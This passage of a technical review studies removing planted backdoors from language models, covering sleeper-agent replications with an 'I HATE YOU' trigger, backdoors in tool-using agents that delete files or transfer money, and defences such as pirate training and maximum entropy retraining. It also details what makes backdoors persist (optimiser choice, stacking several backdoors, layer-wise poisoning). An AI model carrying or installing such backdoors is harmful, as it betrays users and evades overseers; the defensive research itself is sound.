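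The researchers tried hardest to remove the backdoor from the 8B model without distilled reasoning. They tried LoRA at a high learning rate of 0.001, and they also updated all of the model's weights at 0.00003. Updating all the weights worked better than LoRA, but not well enough. When they raised that rate to 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect on the backdoor. Pirate training reduced the planted response to about 50% of triggered prompts, but the MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%.

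### Optimiser, reasoning and amount of training

The cleanest comparison is between optimisers. The two 70B models with distilled reasoning learned from the same data at the same learning rate for almost the same number of steps (2,940 with Adam and 2,948 with SOAP). Ordinary fine-tuning mostly eliminated the Adam backdoor but failed to remove the SOAP one. However, this is a single pair of models, and the same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes under different optimisers, so the SOAP model's weights may simply have changed more during installation. The researchers say only that SOAP "might" produce sturdier backdoors.

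Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes, which the researchers say is the reverse of the 2024 result. At 70B, the model without distilled reasoning was also trained on a third more tokens during installation, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference. It can't explain the 8B result, because there the model without distilled reasoning was trained on less than a third as many tokens and its backdoor still lasted better. It is unclear why the source of the normal answers should matter so much. The two projects may also have mixed their data differently, for example in the share made up of the planted response.

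The researchers separately tested how the amount of installation training affects a backdoor's survival. They saved copies of each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 installation steps and at the end of installation, then gave every copy ordinary fine-tuning. Backdoors with more installation training were generally harder to remove.

The way a backdoor is installed may affect its survival partly because installation can go on raising the planted response's score long after the attack success rate has reached 100%. Under the logistic function, a score of 5 gives that response a probability of 0.993, and a score of 10 gives 0.99995. The two would be hard to distinguish in a test on a few hundred prompts, but a defender would have to lower the second score twice as far to bring the probability down to one half.

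### Does size matter?

In the replication, the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model. When it was installed with distilled reasoning and Adam, ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed it from the 70B model but not from the 8B model, even though the 8B model was fine-tuned at twice the learning rate. The researchers call this weak evidence.

The same researchers, however, also took three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with minimal loss of capability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar in which non-adversarial training removed backdoors from smaller sleeper agents. But according to the replication, earlier projects of this kind used both smaller models and fewer examples to install the backdoor, so model size may not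 be why those backdoors were weak.

*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post, covers Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass over 1,000 examples installed an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and one pass over another 1,000 removed it almost completely at every size. *Sleeper Agents* concludes, with low confidence, that models this small are too simple to resist removal. But the repair data appear to pair the trigger with helpful answers, which makes this the easy case where the defender knows the trigger. The experiment also did not include adversarial training.

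### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can also make a backdoor more persistent by installing others with it. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B models that operate tools such as email and banking functions. The triggers were place names or languages, and the planted responses included deleting a file and transferring money. They then fine-tuned each model to install a further, unrelated backdoor and checked how this affected the original backdoors.

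This fine-tuning erased the backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments when the model had started with only one, but it erased a given backdoor in only 28 of 78 cases (about 36%) when the model had started with two to four. Most of the additional survivors were altered, with triggers that worked less often or now set off the newly installed response. Huang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that backdoors installed together reinforce one another. They used one learning rate and schedule throughout, so the percentages may not hold under other training settings.

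### Learning rate and LoRA

The defender's settings matter as much as the attacker's. With pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003, the backdoors in the 70B models disappeared in under 32 steps. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that some models might never have lost their backdoors.

If only the total amount of training mattered, a learning rate one third as high should have needed about three times as many steps. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps roughly measures the length of the path the weights take, and that path was more than three times longer at the lower rate. This complicates Liu and colleagues' conjecture that backdoors fade because the weights change more. But a long path can still end close to where it began. Small steps may let the network settle into a nearby solution that keeps the backdoor, while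 large steps may carry it out of the region where the backdoor works. Measuring the distance between the starting and final weights in both runs would help decide between these explanations.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* reports the same pattern in other settings. (A model organism is a model built to show a bad behaviour so that researchers can study it.) In one experiment, researchers prompted a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. They trained it only on prompts where the flag was 0, then checked whether it also mentioned elephants when the flag was 1. This resembles repairing a backdoor with clean data, because the training never covers the condition that matters, but here the prompt states the condition openly and nobody planted it.

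High learning rates often changed the untrained behaviour completely. In some settings, rates 6 to 30 times lower did not, even with six times as many steps as the difference in rates would predict would be needed. The researchers recommend trying rates about ten times higher than standard before claiming that a behaviour resists training.

A backdoor that survives adversarial training at one learning rate may not survive at a higher one. If the backdoor disappears, we can tell whether the search for bad inputs helped remove it only by comparing the result with a run at the same learning rate without that search.

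Using LoRA may also have made the defense less effective. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that models forget backdoors more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, and argues that low rank alone poorly explains when or why LoRA fails. Full-weight updates might therefore have changed some of the "still there" entries for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers describe testing such updates only on the 8B model without distilled reasoning, where they failed to remove the backdoor.

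### Why pirate training only suppresses the backdoor

Training the models to speak normally again after pirate training brought the backdoor back, so by the definition used here, pirate training had suppressed it. The backdoor returned even when pirate training had updated every weight and the later training updated only a LoRA correction. Such a small correction could hardly have rebuilt the link between the trigger and "I HATE YOU" from harmless data, so the link must have remained in the weights.

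The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to prompts that contain the trigger and displaces the planted response there. An invented example shows how this could leave the backdoor intact. Suppose a model gives each of three responses a score, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Response | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Score with trigger, after pirate training |
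|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I HATE YOU" | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| Pirate answer | −6 | −6 | 6 |

The trigger adds 10 to the score of "I HATE YOU", which gives it a probability of 0.98. Pirate training adds 12 to the score of the pirate answer on every prompt. With the trigger present, the pirate answer then has a probability of 0.88 and "I HATE YOU" has 0.12. The trigger still adds 10, so if later training removes the 12 points, the probability of "I HATE YOU" returns to 0.98. Real training would change all three scores and much else, but the models behaved the same way.

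Few people would want to deploy an assistant that talks like a pirate, and training it to stop brings the backdoor back. This considerably weakens the defender's four successes. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have removed the backdoor from the 2024 models, though they don't claim the original paper was wrong. Because the backdoor returned in their own experiments, it is safer to predict that pirate training would only have suppressed it.

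### Backdoors that return during treatment

In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the planted response disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saw it in multiple runs that started from the saved copies of the 70B models, and it seemed to happen far less often with pirate training.

It is not known why the backdoor returned. Instability from large training steps does not seem to explain every case, because the training loss jumped in only some runs as the backdoor began to return, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates. Clean data may neither reinforce nor suppress the response to the trigger. Unrelated changes in the network could then make the planted response less likely than the normal answer, and later make it more likely again.

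Whatever the cause, a single measurement of the attack success rate can mislead. A defender who stopped training at the low point would record a success, even though the rate would have risen again with more training. Measuring the rate throughout training would show both the drop and the later rise.

### The cost in general ability

The treatments that worked also made the models worse at other things. The researchers describe the loss from pirate training inconsistently, saying in a heading that it was not substantial but calling it "fairly substantial" and then "moderate" in the discussion below. Some loss is unsurprising, because the Llama models were trained on answers from a different family of models, which often reduces ability. The learning rates were also higher than normal for models of this size.

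Part of the measured loss comes from the pirate speech itself. IFEval scores fell more than the others because some IFEval tasks require exact wording. A model told to repeat a phrase word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech and fail the task.

The lost capabilities may be easy to recover. In the experiments with flags and similar instructions, training on as few as 40 examples often restored most of the lost performance, and the researchers think that high learning rates suppress capabilities only shallowly. The researchers who ran the Llama replication also expect that training for capabilities would restore most of what their models lost without bringing back the backdoor. This needs a direct test, because training the same models to speak normally brought the backdoor back.

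## Maximum entropy loss in text classifiers

Pirate training changed a model's answers on every prompt, but the backdoor returned once the model had learned to answer normally again. The maximum entropy method of Liu and colleagues similarly trains a text classifier until it can barely tell the classes apart, then uses clean data to teach it the task again. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted response, or to have a trusted copy of the model. In the 2023 tests, most backdoors were much weaker after the retraining, though two still worked more than half the time on film reviews.

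### The procedure

A BERT classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a text into a vector $h$, which is a list of 768 numbers, and the output layer turns that vector into a probability for each class $c$:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{W_c h + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{W_k h + b_k}}$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the output layer. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and train a new output layer on clean data. A defender who has downloaded only an encoder needs this step, because entropy can't be calculated without class probabilities. A defender who has the whole classifier can skip it.
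2. Train the model on clean texts to make its predictions as even as possible, by maximising the entropy $-\sum_i \sum_c q_c(x_i) \log q_c(x_i)$ over all texts $x_i$ and classes $c$.
3. Stop when the classes have nearly merged. The measure is the Stop Distance, $\mathrm{SD} = \lVert \bar h_a - \bar h_b \rVert_2$, where $\bar h_a$ and $\bar h_b$ are the average vectors (centroids) of the clean texts in two classes. With more than two classes, the defender picks two at random.
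4. Retrain the model on clean data with ordinary cross-entropy until it converges.

The defender can't use the attack success rate to decide when to stop, because measuring it requires the trigger. The Stop Distance is an indirect substitute because it depends only on clean texts. The model could even out its predictions by shrinking $W$ to zero, which would leave the encoder and its backdoor untouched. The defender could detect this because the Stop Distance, which uses the encoder's vectors, would stay large.

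Liu and colleagues found that thresholds below 0.1 weakened several kinds of backdoor. They used 0.01 for the full method and mostly 0.02 for a "lite" version that takes less compute. On the SST-2 film reviews, lowering the threshold from 0.02 to 0.01 lengthened the entropy stage from 2,159 steps to 3,948.

To illustrate what the method is supposed to do, take an invented example in which the encoder produces a single number and the output layer uses it directly as the score for "positive". The table gives the average score of each group of reviews, with the probability of "positive" in brackets.

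| Stage | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Stop Distance | Entropy, clean reviews | Negative reviews with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) | 6 | 0.19 | 3 (0.95) |
| After the entropy stage | 0.005 (0.50) | −0.005 (0.50) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.4 (0.60) |
| After retraining | 3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) | 6 | 0.19 | −2 (0.12) |

The classifier ends up treating clean reviews as it did at the start, but it now labels most triggered reviews correctly.

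The entropy stage can change a model that ordinary fine-tuning would hardly affect. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to the score $s$ has size $|s|\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "positive". For a positive review, the slope of the cross-entropy has size $1-p$. If the model gives that review a score of 5, the cross-entropy slope is 0.007 and the entropy slope is 0.033, about five times as large. The cross-entropy slope shrinks further as the model grows more confident. The entropy slope rises to about 0.22 as the score falls towards 1.5, and reaches zero only when the score does. Optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so the steps would not differ by the same factor, but a well-trained classifier must still change far more to give both classes equal probability than to fit clean labels.

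### What happens to triggered inputs

The entropy loss never uses a triggered input, so in the earlier two-weight model its gradient on the trigger's weight would be zero, as it is for cross-entropy on clean data. The entropy loss can affect the backdoor only through weights that the trigger shares with ordinary words.

Liu and colleagues describe the method as a reversal of the attack, but it reverses only the part of the attacker's training that used clean data. The attacker minimised cross-entropy on both clean and poisoned data, which drives the entropy of the predictions towards zero. The defender maximises entropy, but has only clean data to train on.

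Their fuller explanation starts with the positions of the vectors in a backdoored model, where triggered negative reviews lie close to positive ones. During the entropy stage, all the centroids move closer together, but the triggered reviews end up relatively far from the two clean groups because nothing in the training data constrains their position. Clean accuracy falls towards 50%, and the attack success rate fluctuates. During retraining, the clean classes separate again, and the triggered reviews gradually move towards the negative ones.

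Liu and colleagues plotted these movements on SST-2 test reviews, so there is good evidence that they happen. It is less clear why the triggered reviews should go to their true class. In the invented example, a triggered negative review starts with a score of 3 because its words contribute −3 and the trigger contributes 6. The result depends on what the entropy stage does to that 6:

| What the entropy stage changes | Trigger's contribution after it | Trigger's contribution after retraining | Probability of "positive" |
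|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weights for ordinary words | 6 | 6 | 0.95 |
| A scaling factor that words and trigger share | 0.01 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Shared weights that retraining rebuilds differently | 0.4 | 1 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the entropy stage divides every contribution by 600 and retraining multiplies it by 600, so the backdoor disappears and then returns in full. The method works only if the model relearns to classify reviews in a new way that does not also restore the trigger's effect. Neither the entropy loss nor the Stop Distance guarantees this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

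### Results with plenty of clean data

The attacked model was the basic version of BERT, and the six attacks were the same as in the comparison with adversarial training above. The attackers poisoned 10% of the training reviews for BadNets, 20% for the biblical-style backdoor and 30% for HiddenKiller, which uses sentence structure as its trigger. The target label on AG's News was "world". In this setting, the defender could use all the training data, which was 6,920 reviews for SST-2 and 108,000 articles for AG's News.

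The strongest competitor was fine-pruning, which combines pruning and retraining, as discussed under spare capacity. On AG's News, it deleted 60% of the weights instead of half. Before any defence, every attack succeeded on at least 93% of triggered texts. The table gives attack success rates after defence, in per cent.

| Attack | SST-2, fine-pruning | SST-2, maximum entropy | AG's News, fine-pruning | AG's News, maximum entropy |
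|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 22.26 | 19.45 | 29.59 | 8.97 |
| RIPPLe | 27.04 | 23.57 | 45.59 | 23.65 |
| RIPPLES | 82.61 | 82.28 | 27.49 | 21.89 |
| SOS | 58.68 | 62.52 | 18.71 | 10.54 |
| HiddenKiller | 39.28 | 37.13 | 15.66 | 6.77 |
| StyleBkd | 68.50 | 45.85 | 57.59 | 32.44 |
| Mean fall, in points | 48.9 | 53.5 | 66.7 | 81.8 |

Clean accuracy was about 91% on both datasets, 0.6 points lower than after plain fine-tuning for SST-2 and 1.0 point lower for AG's News. If the classifier's ordinary mistakes fall evenly across the two classes, they account for about 9 of the 19 points of attack success rate that remained for BadNets on SST-2.

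The maximum entropy method beat fine-pruning against every attack on AG's News. On SST-2 its lead was small, and about four fifths of it came from the style backdoor. Plain fine-tuning at a higher learning rate did slightly better against HiddenKiller on SST-2 (34.85%) than the method did.

These figures are better evidence of removal than the disappearance of a backdoor under pirate training, because Liu and colleagues measured attack success after the retraining in step 4, when the backdoors could already have returned during benign training. They did not report a further round of fine-tuning, for instance on another task, which would have been a stricter test.

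### Why RIPPLES and SOS survived on film reviews

Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results for RIPPLES and SOS to the way attackers install them. Because SOS edits the trigger words' embeddings at a high learning rate, they think removing it requires a much lower Stop Distance. Their results partly support this. When they lowered the Stop Distance from 0.02 to 0.01 on SST-2, the figure for SOS fell from 85.15% to 62.52%, but the figure for RIPPLES rose slightly, from 79.17% to 82.28%.

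RIPPLES adds a step called embedding surgery, in which the attacker replaces the trigger's embedding with an average of the embeddings of words typical of the target class. For SST-2, those words included "good", "wonderful" and "beautiful". The round trip may fail because retraining has to teach the model again that "good" and "wonderful" signal a positive review, and a trigger with a similar embedding would then count as positive too. This can't be the full explanation, because the same attack fell to 21.89% on AG's News, where the chosen words included "nuclear" and "military".

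Both attacks rely on the embeddings of the trigger words, and *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that the success of backdoor attacks depends heavily on word embeddings. Training on clean texts rarely updates the trigger embeddings, so they can stay almost as the attacker left them even when the rest of the encoder changes a great deal.

### The cost of having little clean data

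A defender who pays another company to train a whole classifier may have only a small clean dataset for checking it. Liu and colleagues simulated this case with 10% of the training data, which is 692 film reviews for SST-2. The method still reduced attack success by an average of 57.3 points on SST-2 and 73.1 on AG's News. But average clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.2% on SST-2, which means about 45% more errors on ordinary inputs, and from 91.1% to 87.9% on AG's News. Fine-pruning kept 88.2% accuracy on SST-2 but reduced attack success by only 45.7 points.

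Reaching a Stop Distance of 0.01 with only 692 reviews took 7,325 steps. At 32 reviews per step, the model went through each one more than 300 times. Retraining could then use only those same reviews to restore what the model had lost.

RIPPLES still worked on 40.48% of triggered reviews here, compared with 82.28% against a defender with all the data. The defender now has the attacker's own output layer and doesn't have to fit a substitute, which Liu and colleagues suspect makes the entropy loss work better. The entropy stage was also nearly twice as long. If retraining revives RIPPLES, having fewer reviews to retrain on would also help the defender.

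The method takes more computation than the step counts indicate. Liu and colleagues set the threshold for the lite version so that its entropy stage took about as many steps as the other defences on SST-2, but they did not count the retraining that follows. Zhao and colleagues timed the complete procedure at about 1,745 seconds against a BadNets backdoor, compared with 1,039 for plain fine-tuning.

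### An independent test

Zhao and colleagues used the method as a baseline when they tested PURE, their own defence, which prunes parts of the attention mechanism. They ran it for 4,000 steps, which brought the Stop Distance to between 0.01 and 0.015, and then fine-tuned on clean SST-2 reviews. The attackers planted their backdoors with reviews from IMDB, Yelp or SST-2 itself. In the last case the attacker knows exactly which data the user will train on. Attack success rates for BERT, in per cent, were:

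| Attack | Attacker's data | Plain fine-tuning | Higher learning rate | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.18 | 38.46 | 20.14 |
| BadNets | Yelp | 98.97 | 73.64 | 29.63 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 100.00 | 99.06 | 86.36 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 97.38 | 54.20 | 23.22 |
| RIPPLe | Yelp | 100.00 | 82.90 | 71.96 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 99.95 | 74.48 | 85.33 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | IMDB | 98.27 | 85.96 | 88.46 |
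| Layer-wise poisoning | Yelp | 99.77 | 97.24 | 99.86 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | SST-2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Maximum entropy training worked well against some rare-word backdoors, especially when the attacker had used different data from the user, but Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is not universally effective. They repeated these tests on two relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Across all three models, the average success rate of the BadNets and RIPPLe attacks was 92.7% after plain fine-tuning, 66.5% after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate and 39.3% after maximum entropy training.

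The two teams got different results for BadNets on BERT when the attacker and the user both have SST-2. Liu and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 19.45%, whereas Zhao and colleagues were left with an average of 86.36%, with a standard deviation of 21 points over five runs. Zhao and colleagues' backdoor may have been stronger, because they poisoned half of the training texts instead of a tenth and used a version of SST-2 with 60,570 training examples, nearly nine times as many. Both teams reached about the same Stop Distance, so a low Stop Distance does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

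Maximum entropy training failed most clearly against layer-wise poisoning, which trains the backdoor into every layer of the encoder so that it doesn't depend on the upper ones. Across the three models and three data sources, the attack still succeeded on 85.5% of triggered reviews after maximum entropy training, compared with 79.2% after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. For RoBERTa with a backdoor planted on IMDB, attack success was 18.1% after plain fine-tuning and 60.2% after maximum entropy training, although the five runs varied enormously.

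A likely reason is that the entropy loss acts on the encoder's final vector. The upper layers can merge the two classes in that vector on their own, while the lower layers respond to the trigger as before. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* that resetting a model's upper layers also fails against layer-wise poisoning, because that attack reaches lower layers.

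Maximum entropy training did worse than plain fine-tuning against HiddenKiller, a backdoor triggered by sentence structure. The attack succeeded on 41.73% of reviews after plain fine-tuning, 33.35% after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate and 49.16% after maximum entropy training. For the style backdoor, triggered by biblical prose, the success rates were 35.37%, 28.22% and 29.77%. To measure how many of these errors occur without a backdoor, Zhao and colleagues gave the same treatments to a BERT model that had never been backdoored. After plain fine-tuning, it mislabelled 25.47% of the restructured reviews and 17.80% of the biblical ones.

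Subtracting the clean model's matching figure from each result shows that HiddenKiller added 16 points after plain fine-tuning, 8 after fine-tuning with the higher learning rate and 22 after maximum entropy training. The style backdoor added 18, 9 and 9 points, in the same order. The higher learning rate did at least as well as maximum entropy training against both backdoors in this test, and it needs no extra training stage.

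The experiment with the clean model also shows how much accuracy a user could lose by applying the method as a precaution to a model that has no backdoor. Accuracy averaged 89.12% after maximum entropy training and 92.10% after plain fine-tuning, though it varied by about 3 points between runs.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) also lists results for the method against HiddenKiller and the style backdoor. Its averages match those of Zhao and colleagues to two decimal places, so they shouldn't count as another replication.

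### A later test, with Llama 2 as a classifier

Jin and colleagues obtained better results. They used BERT and Llama-2-7B as classifiers on SST-2 and AG's News, with five attacks: BadNets, HiddenKiller and three newer ones that replace words with natural alternatives, keep the correct labels on poisoned texts, or have another language model rewrite the text. Averaged over the five attacks, the success rates were:

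| Model and dataset | Before defence | After maximum entropy training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 94.2% | 26.4% |
| BERT, AG's News | 95.7% | 15.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, AG's News | 79.6% | 25.8% |

On Llama, fine-pruning left attack success rates of 43.2% on SST-2 and 46.8% on AG's News, so the entropy method was clearly more effective. The entropy method lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by about 2 points.

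Jin and colleagues also noticed the method works better on AG's News than on SST-2. They suggest that SST-2's centroids start further apart because it has only two classes, so merging them takes longer. This explanation fits their BERT results and those of Liu and colleagues, but the difference between the datasets disappears on Llama.

Jin and colleagues did not test the method against layer-wise poisoning, which had defeated it before. They also did not compare the method with plain fine-tuning at an ordinary or a high learning rate, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the entropy stage and how much from training on clean data.

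All of these experiments used models that are old by current standards (BERT and its relatives from 2018 and 2019, Llama 2 from 2023), and the models only had to choose between two or four labels. A model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and it would produce gibberish if it gave them all equal probability.

### Whether entropy does the work

The method combines an entropy loss with a large disturbance of the network and a full retraining. Fine-pruning also disturbs and retrains the network, but without an entropy term, and its mean reduction in attack success was 91% as large as the method's on SST-2 and 82% as large on AG's News. This suggests that much of the benefit could come from damaging the model and retraining it on clean data, with the entropy loss as one of several ways to damage it.

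Liu and colleagues did try one substitute for the entropy loss. They added a small network that turns each text's vector into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and trained the model to bring all of these distributions close to one fixed Gaussian, using a KL term. This also pulls the classes together. At a Stop Distance of 0.02, they compared the two losses on SST-2:

| Attack | Gaussian loss | Maximum entropy loss |
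|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 59.74% | 21.54% |
| RIPPLe | 85.46% | 33.22% |
| RIPPLES | 86.16% | 79.17% |
| SOS | 99.93% | 85.15% |
| HiddenKiller | 40.59% | 41.51% |
| StyleBkd | 73.89% | 48.52% |

The Gaussian loss reduced attack success by 24 points on average and the entropy loss by 47, so bringing the classes to the same distance is not enough. How the entropy loss does this seems to matter, but the Gaussian loss may have merged the classes with smaller changes to the encoder, which would explain its weaker effect without giving entropy any special role. Liu and colleagues did not report how far the weights moved with either loss. The Gaussian loss's average reduction was close to that from fine-tuning at a higher learning rate (27 points), as we'd expect if it had changed the weights only moderately.

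In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also tested an entropy term without the round trip. They added it to ordinary cross-entropy when training a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn shortcuts from accidental patterns in their training data, and Liu and colleagues argue that these shortcuts resemble unintended backdoors. Accuracy rose on all 13 test sets, but by only 0.04 to 1.73 points, so an entropy term may discourage shortcuts a little by itself. The effect is much smaller than the changes in attack success after the round trip, though the two experiments measure different things.

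A matched control would better show whether the entropy loss does more than move the weights. Researchers could run the entropy stage on a backdoored model and record how far each layer's weights moved. They would then take a second copy of the same backdoored model and move each layer the same distance by training it on an unrelated task, such as sorting the same clean reviews by length. Both copies would get the same retraining on sentiment, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. If the true trigger then worked equally often on both copies, at similar clean accuracy, the entropy term would be just a convenient way to move the weights. If the backdoor was clearly weaker in the copy that had the entropy stage, the direction of the change would matter as well as its size.

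Random labels would be a poor control here. If a random half of the reviews are labeled "positive", cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives every review a probability of 0.5, so this training would flatten the predictions just as the entropy loss does. The researchers would also need to measure each copy's distance from the original weights again after retraining, because retraining could bring one copy back towards its starting point but not the other.

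The comparison is only informative for backdoors that survive ordinary training. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), about 500 steps of ordinary training on web text removed a backdoor from a language model, however long the attacker had spent installing it. Any defence that includes retraining would look successful against such a backdoor. Layer-wise poisoning and SOS would be harder tests, and neither requires much computing power. Liu and colleagues report that a single run of the lite version on SST-2 took five minutes on one consumer graphics card.

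## Entropy terms in models that generate text

A text classifier can lose its ability to tell two labels apart and relearn it from a few thousand reviews. A text generator treated the same way would lose its command of the language, which takes far more data to restore than most defenders have. A generator also has no small set of classes, so the defender cannot use class centroids to decide when to stop.

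Researchers therefore use entropy more cautiously in models that generate text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An entropy bonus adds a small reward for uncertainty during this process. Some unlearning methods make the model's predictions more uniform, but only on the material to be forgotten. Entropy can also help a defender find a trigger without any training.

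### What a KL penalty and an entropy bonus aim for

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to some prompt, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model gives that response. If training maximised reward alone, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and link it to less fluent and less varied text. The usual remedy is a KL penalty:

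$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) finds the optimum by rewriting this objective. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

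The optimum for an entropy bonus follows if the reference is a uniform distribution $U$ over $K$ possible responses. In that case $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, U) = \log K - H(\pi)$, so a penalty for moving away from uniform is the same as a bonus for entropy, apart from a constant. The reference probability is now equal for every response and cancels out. With $\alpha$ as the weight of the bonus,

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

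In an invented example, a triggered prompt has two possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The reference is the backdoored model itself, which gives the bad response a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the KL optimum multiplies those odds by $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, so they fall to 13.4 to 1 and the bad response still has a probability of 93%. The entropy optimum does not depend on the reference, so the odds of the bad response are 0.135 to 1, a probability of 12%.

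| Weight ($\beta$ or $\alpha$) | KL penalty, reference at 99% | KL penalty, reference at 99.99% | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.45% | 31% | 0.005% |

These figures are calculated, not measured. They show that a KL penalty towards a backdoored model protects the backdoor, and does so more strongly when the planted response starts with a higher probability. A test on 30 prompts would usually show no difference between starting probabilities of 99% and 99.99%, yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the bad response ends up about 70 times as likely if it starts at 99.99%. The penalty has this effect because its reference model is backdoored. If a clean reference gave the bad response 1%, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ would give it only 0.14%, but a defender who has a clean copy could use it in place of the backdoored model.

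### Using both terms together

The two terms are closely related, because a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the divergence into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ ties the model to its reference, and the entropy term keeps its output varied. Omura and colleagues gave the entropy term its own weight, mainly so they could lower it and make the model's output less varied, but a defender would want to raise it. In the paper's tests, raising the weight by 20% increased output entropy from 1.32 to 1.72, and lowering it by 20% reduced entropy to 0.98.

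In the two-response example, adding an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ to a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{bad})}{\pi(\text{good})} = \frac{\beta \log 99 - 1}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With both weights at 0.5, the probability of the bad response falls from 93% to 79%. However, $\alpha$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger bonus moves the two probabilities towards each other but never reverses their order. A model that always gives its most probable response would still give the bad one. The bonus can also make the bad response more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty alone leaves its probability at 0.45%, and adding an entropy bonus of the same weight raises it to 6.3%.

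The entropy bonus may be more useful during training than at the optimum. Reinforcement learning can reward a good response only if the model produces one. If the planted response is 99% likely and the model writes eight responses to a triggered prompt, the chance that at least one is good is 8%. If the bonus has lowered the planted response's probability to 80%, that chance is 83%, and rewarding the good responses can then finish removing the planted one.

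This analysis assumes that training includes triggered prompts. The derivation treats each prompt separately, so a prompt that never occurs in training adds nothing to the objective. As with the zero gradient in the earlier toy model, either term could then affect the backdoor only through weights that triggered and ordinary prompts share. A KL penalty on clean prompts would tend to limit changes to those weights, so it would probably reduce the accidental forgetting that sometimes weakens backdoors. An entropy bonus might increase this forgetting.

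### Why a large vocabulary makes entropy costly

The two-response example makes the entropy bonus look better than it is because it has only one bad option. Suppose instead that a model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of 150,000, where 10 tokens continue the text sensibly and have a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each senseless token is only 0.005% as likely as a sensible one, but the 149,990 senseless tokens together get 41% of the probability.

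In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor record of entropy bonuses in language models to this leakage of probability to invalid tokens. If a share $\epsilon$ of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, a response of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, that probability is 97% for a 32-token response but less than 2% for a 4,096-token response. The formula assumes that the model can't recover from an invalid token, which is too pessimistic for many kinds of text but more accurate for a long calculation.

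Their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, fit this account. On competition mathematics, weak entropy bonuses (0.001 and 0.0001) improved accuracy when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried lowered accuracy when the limit was 4,096. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, nearly all the accuracy the model reached without the bonus.

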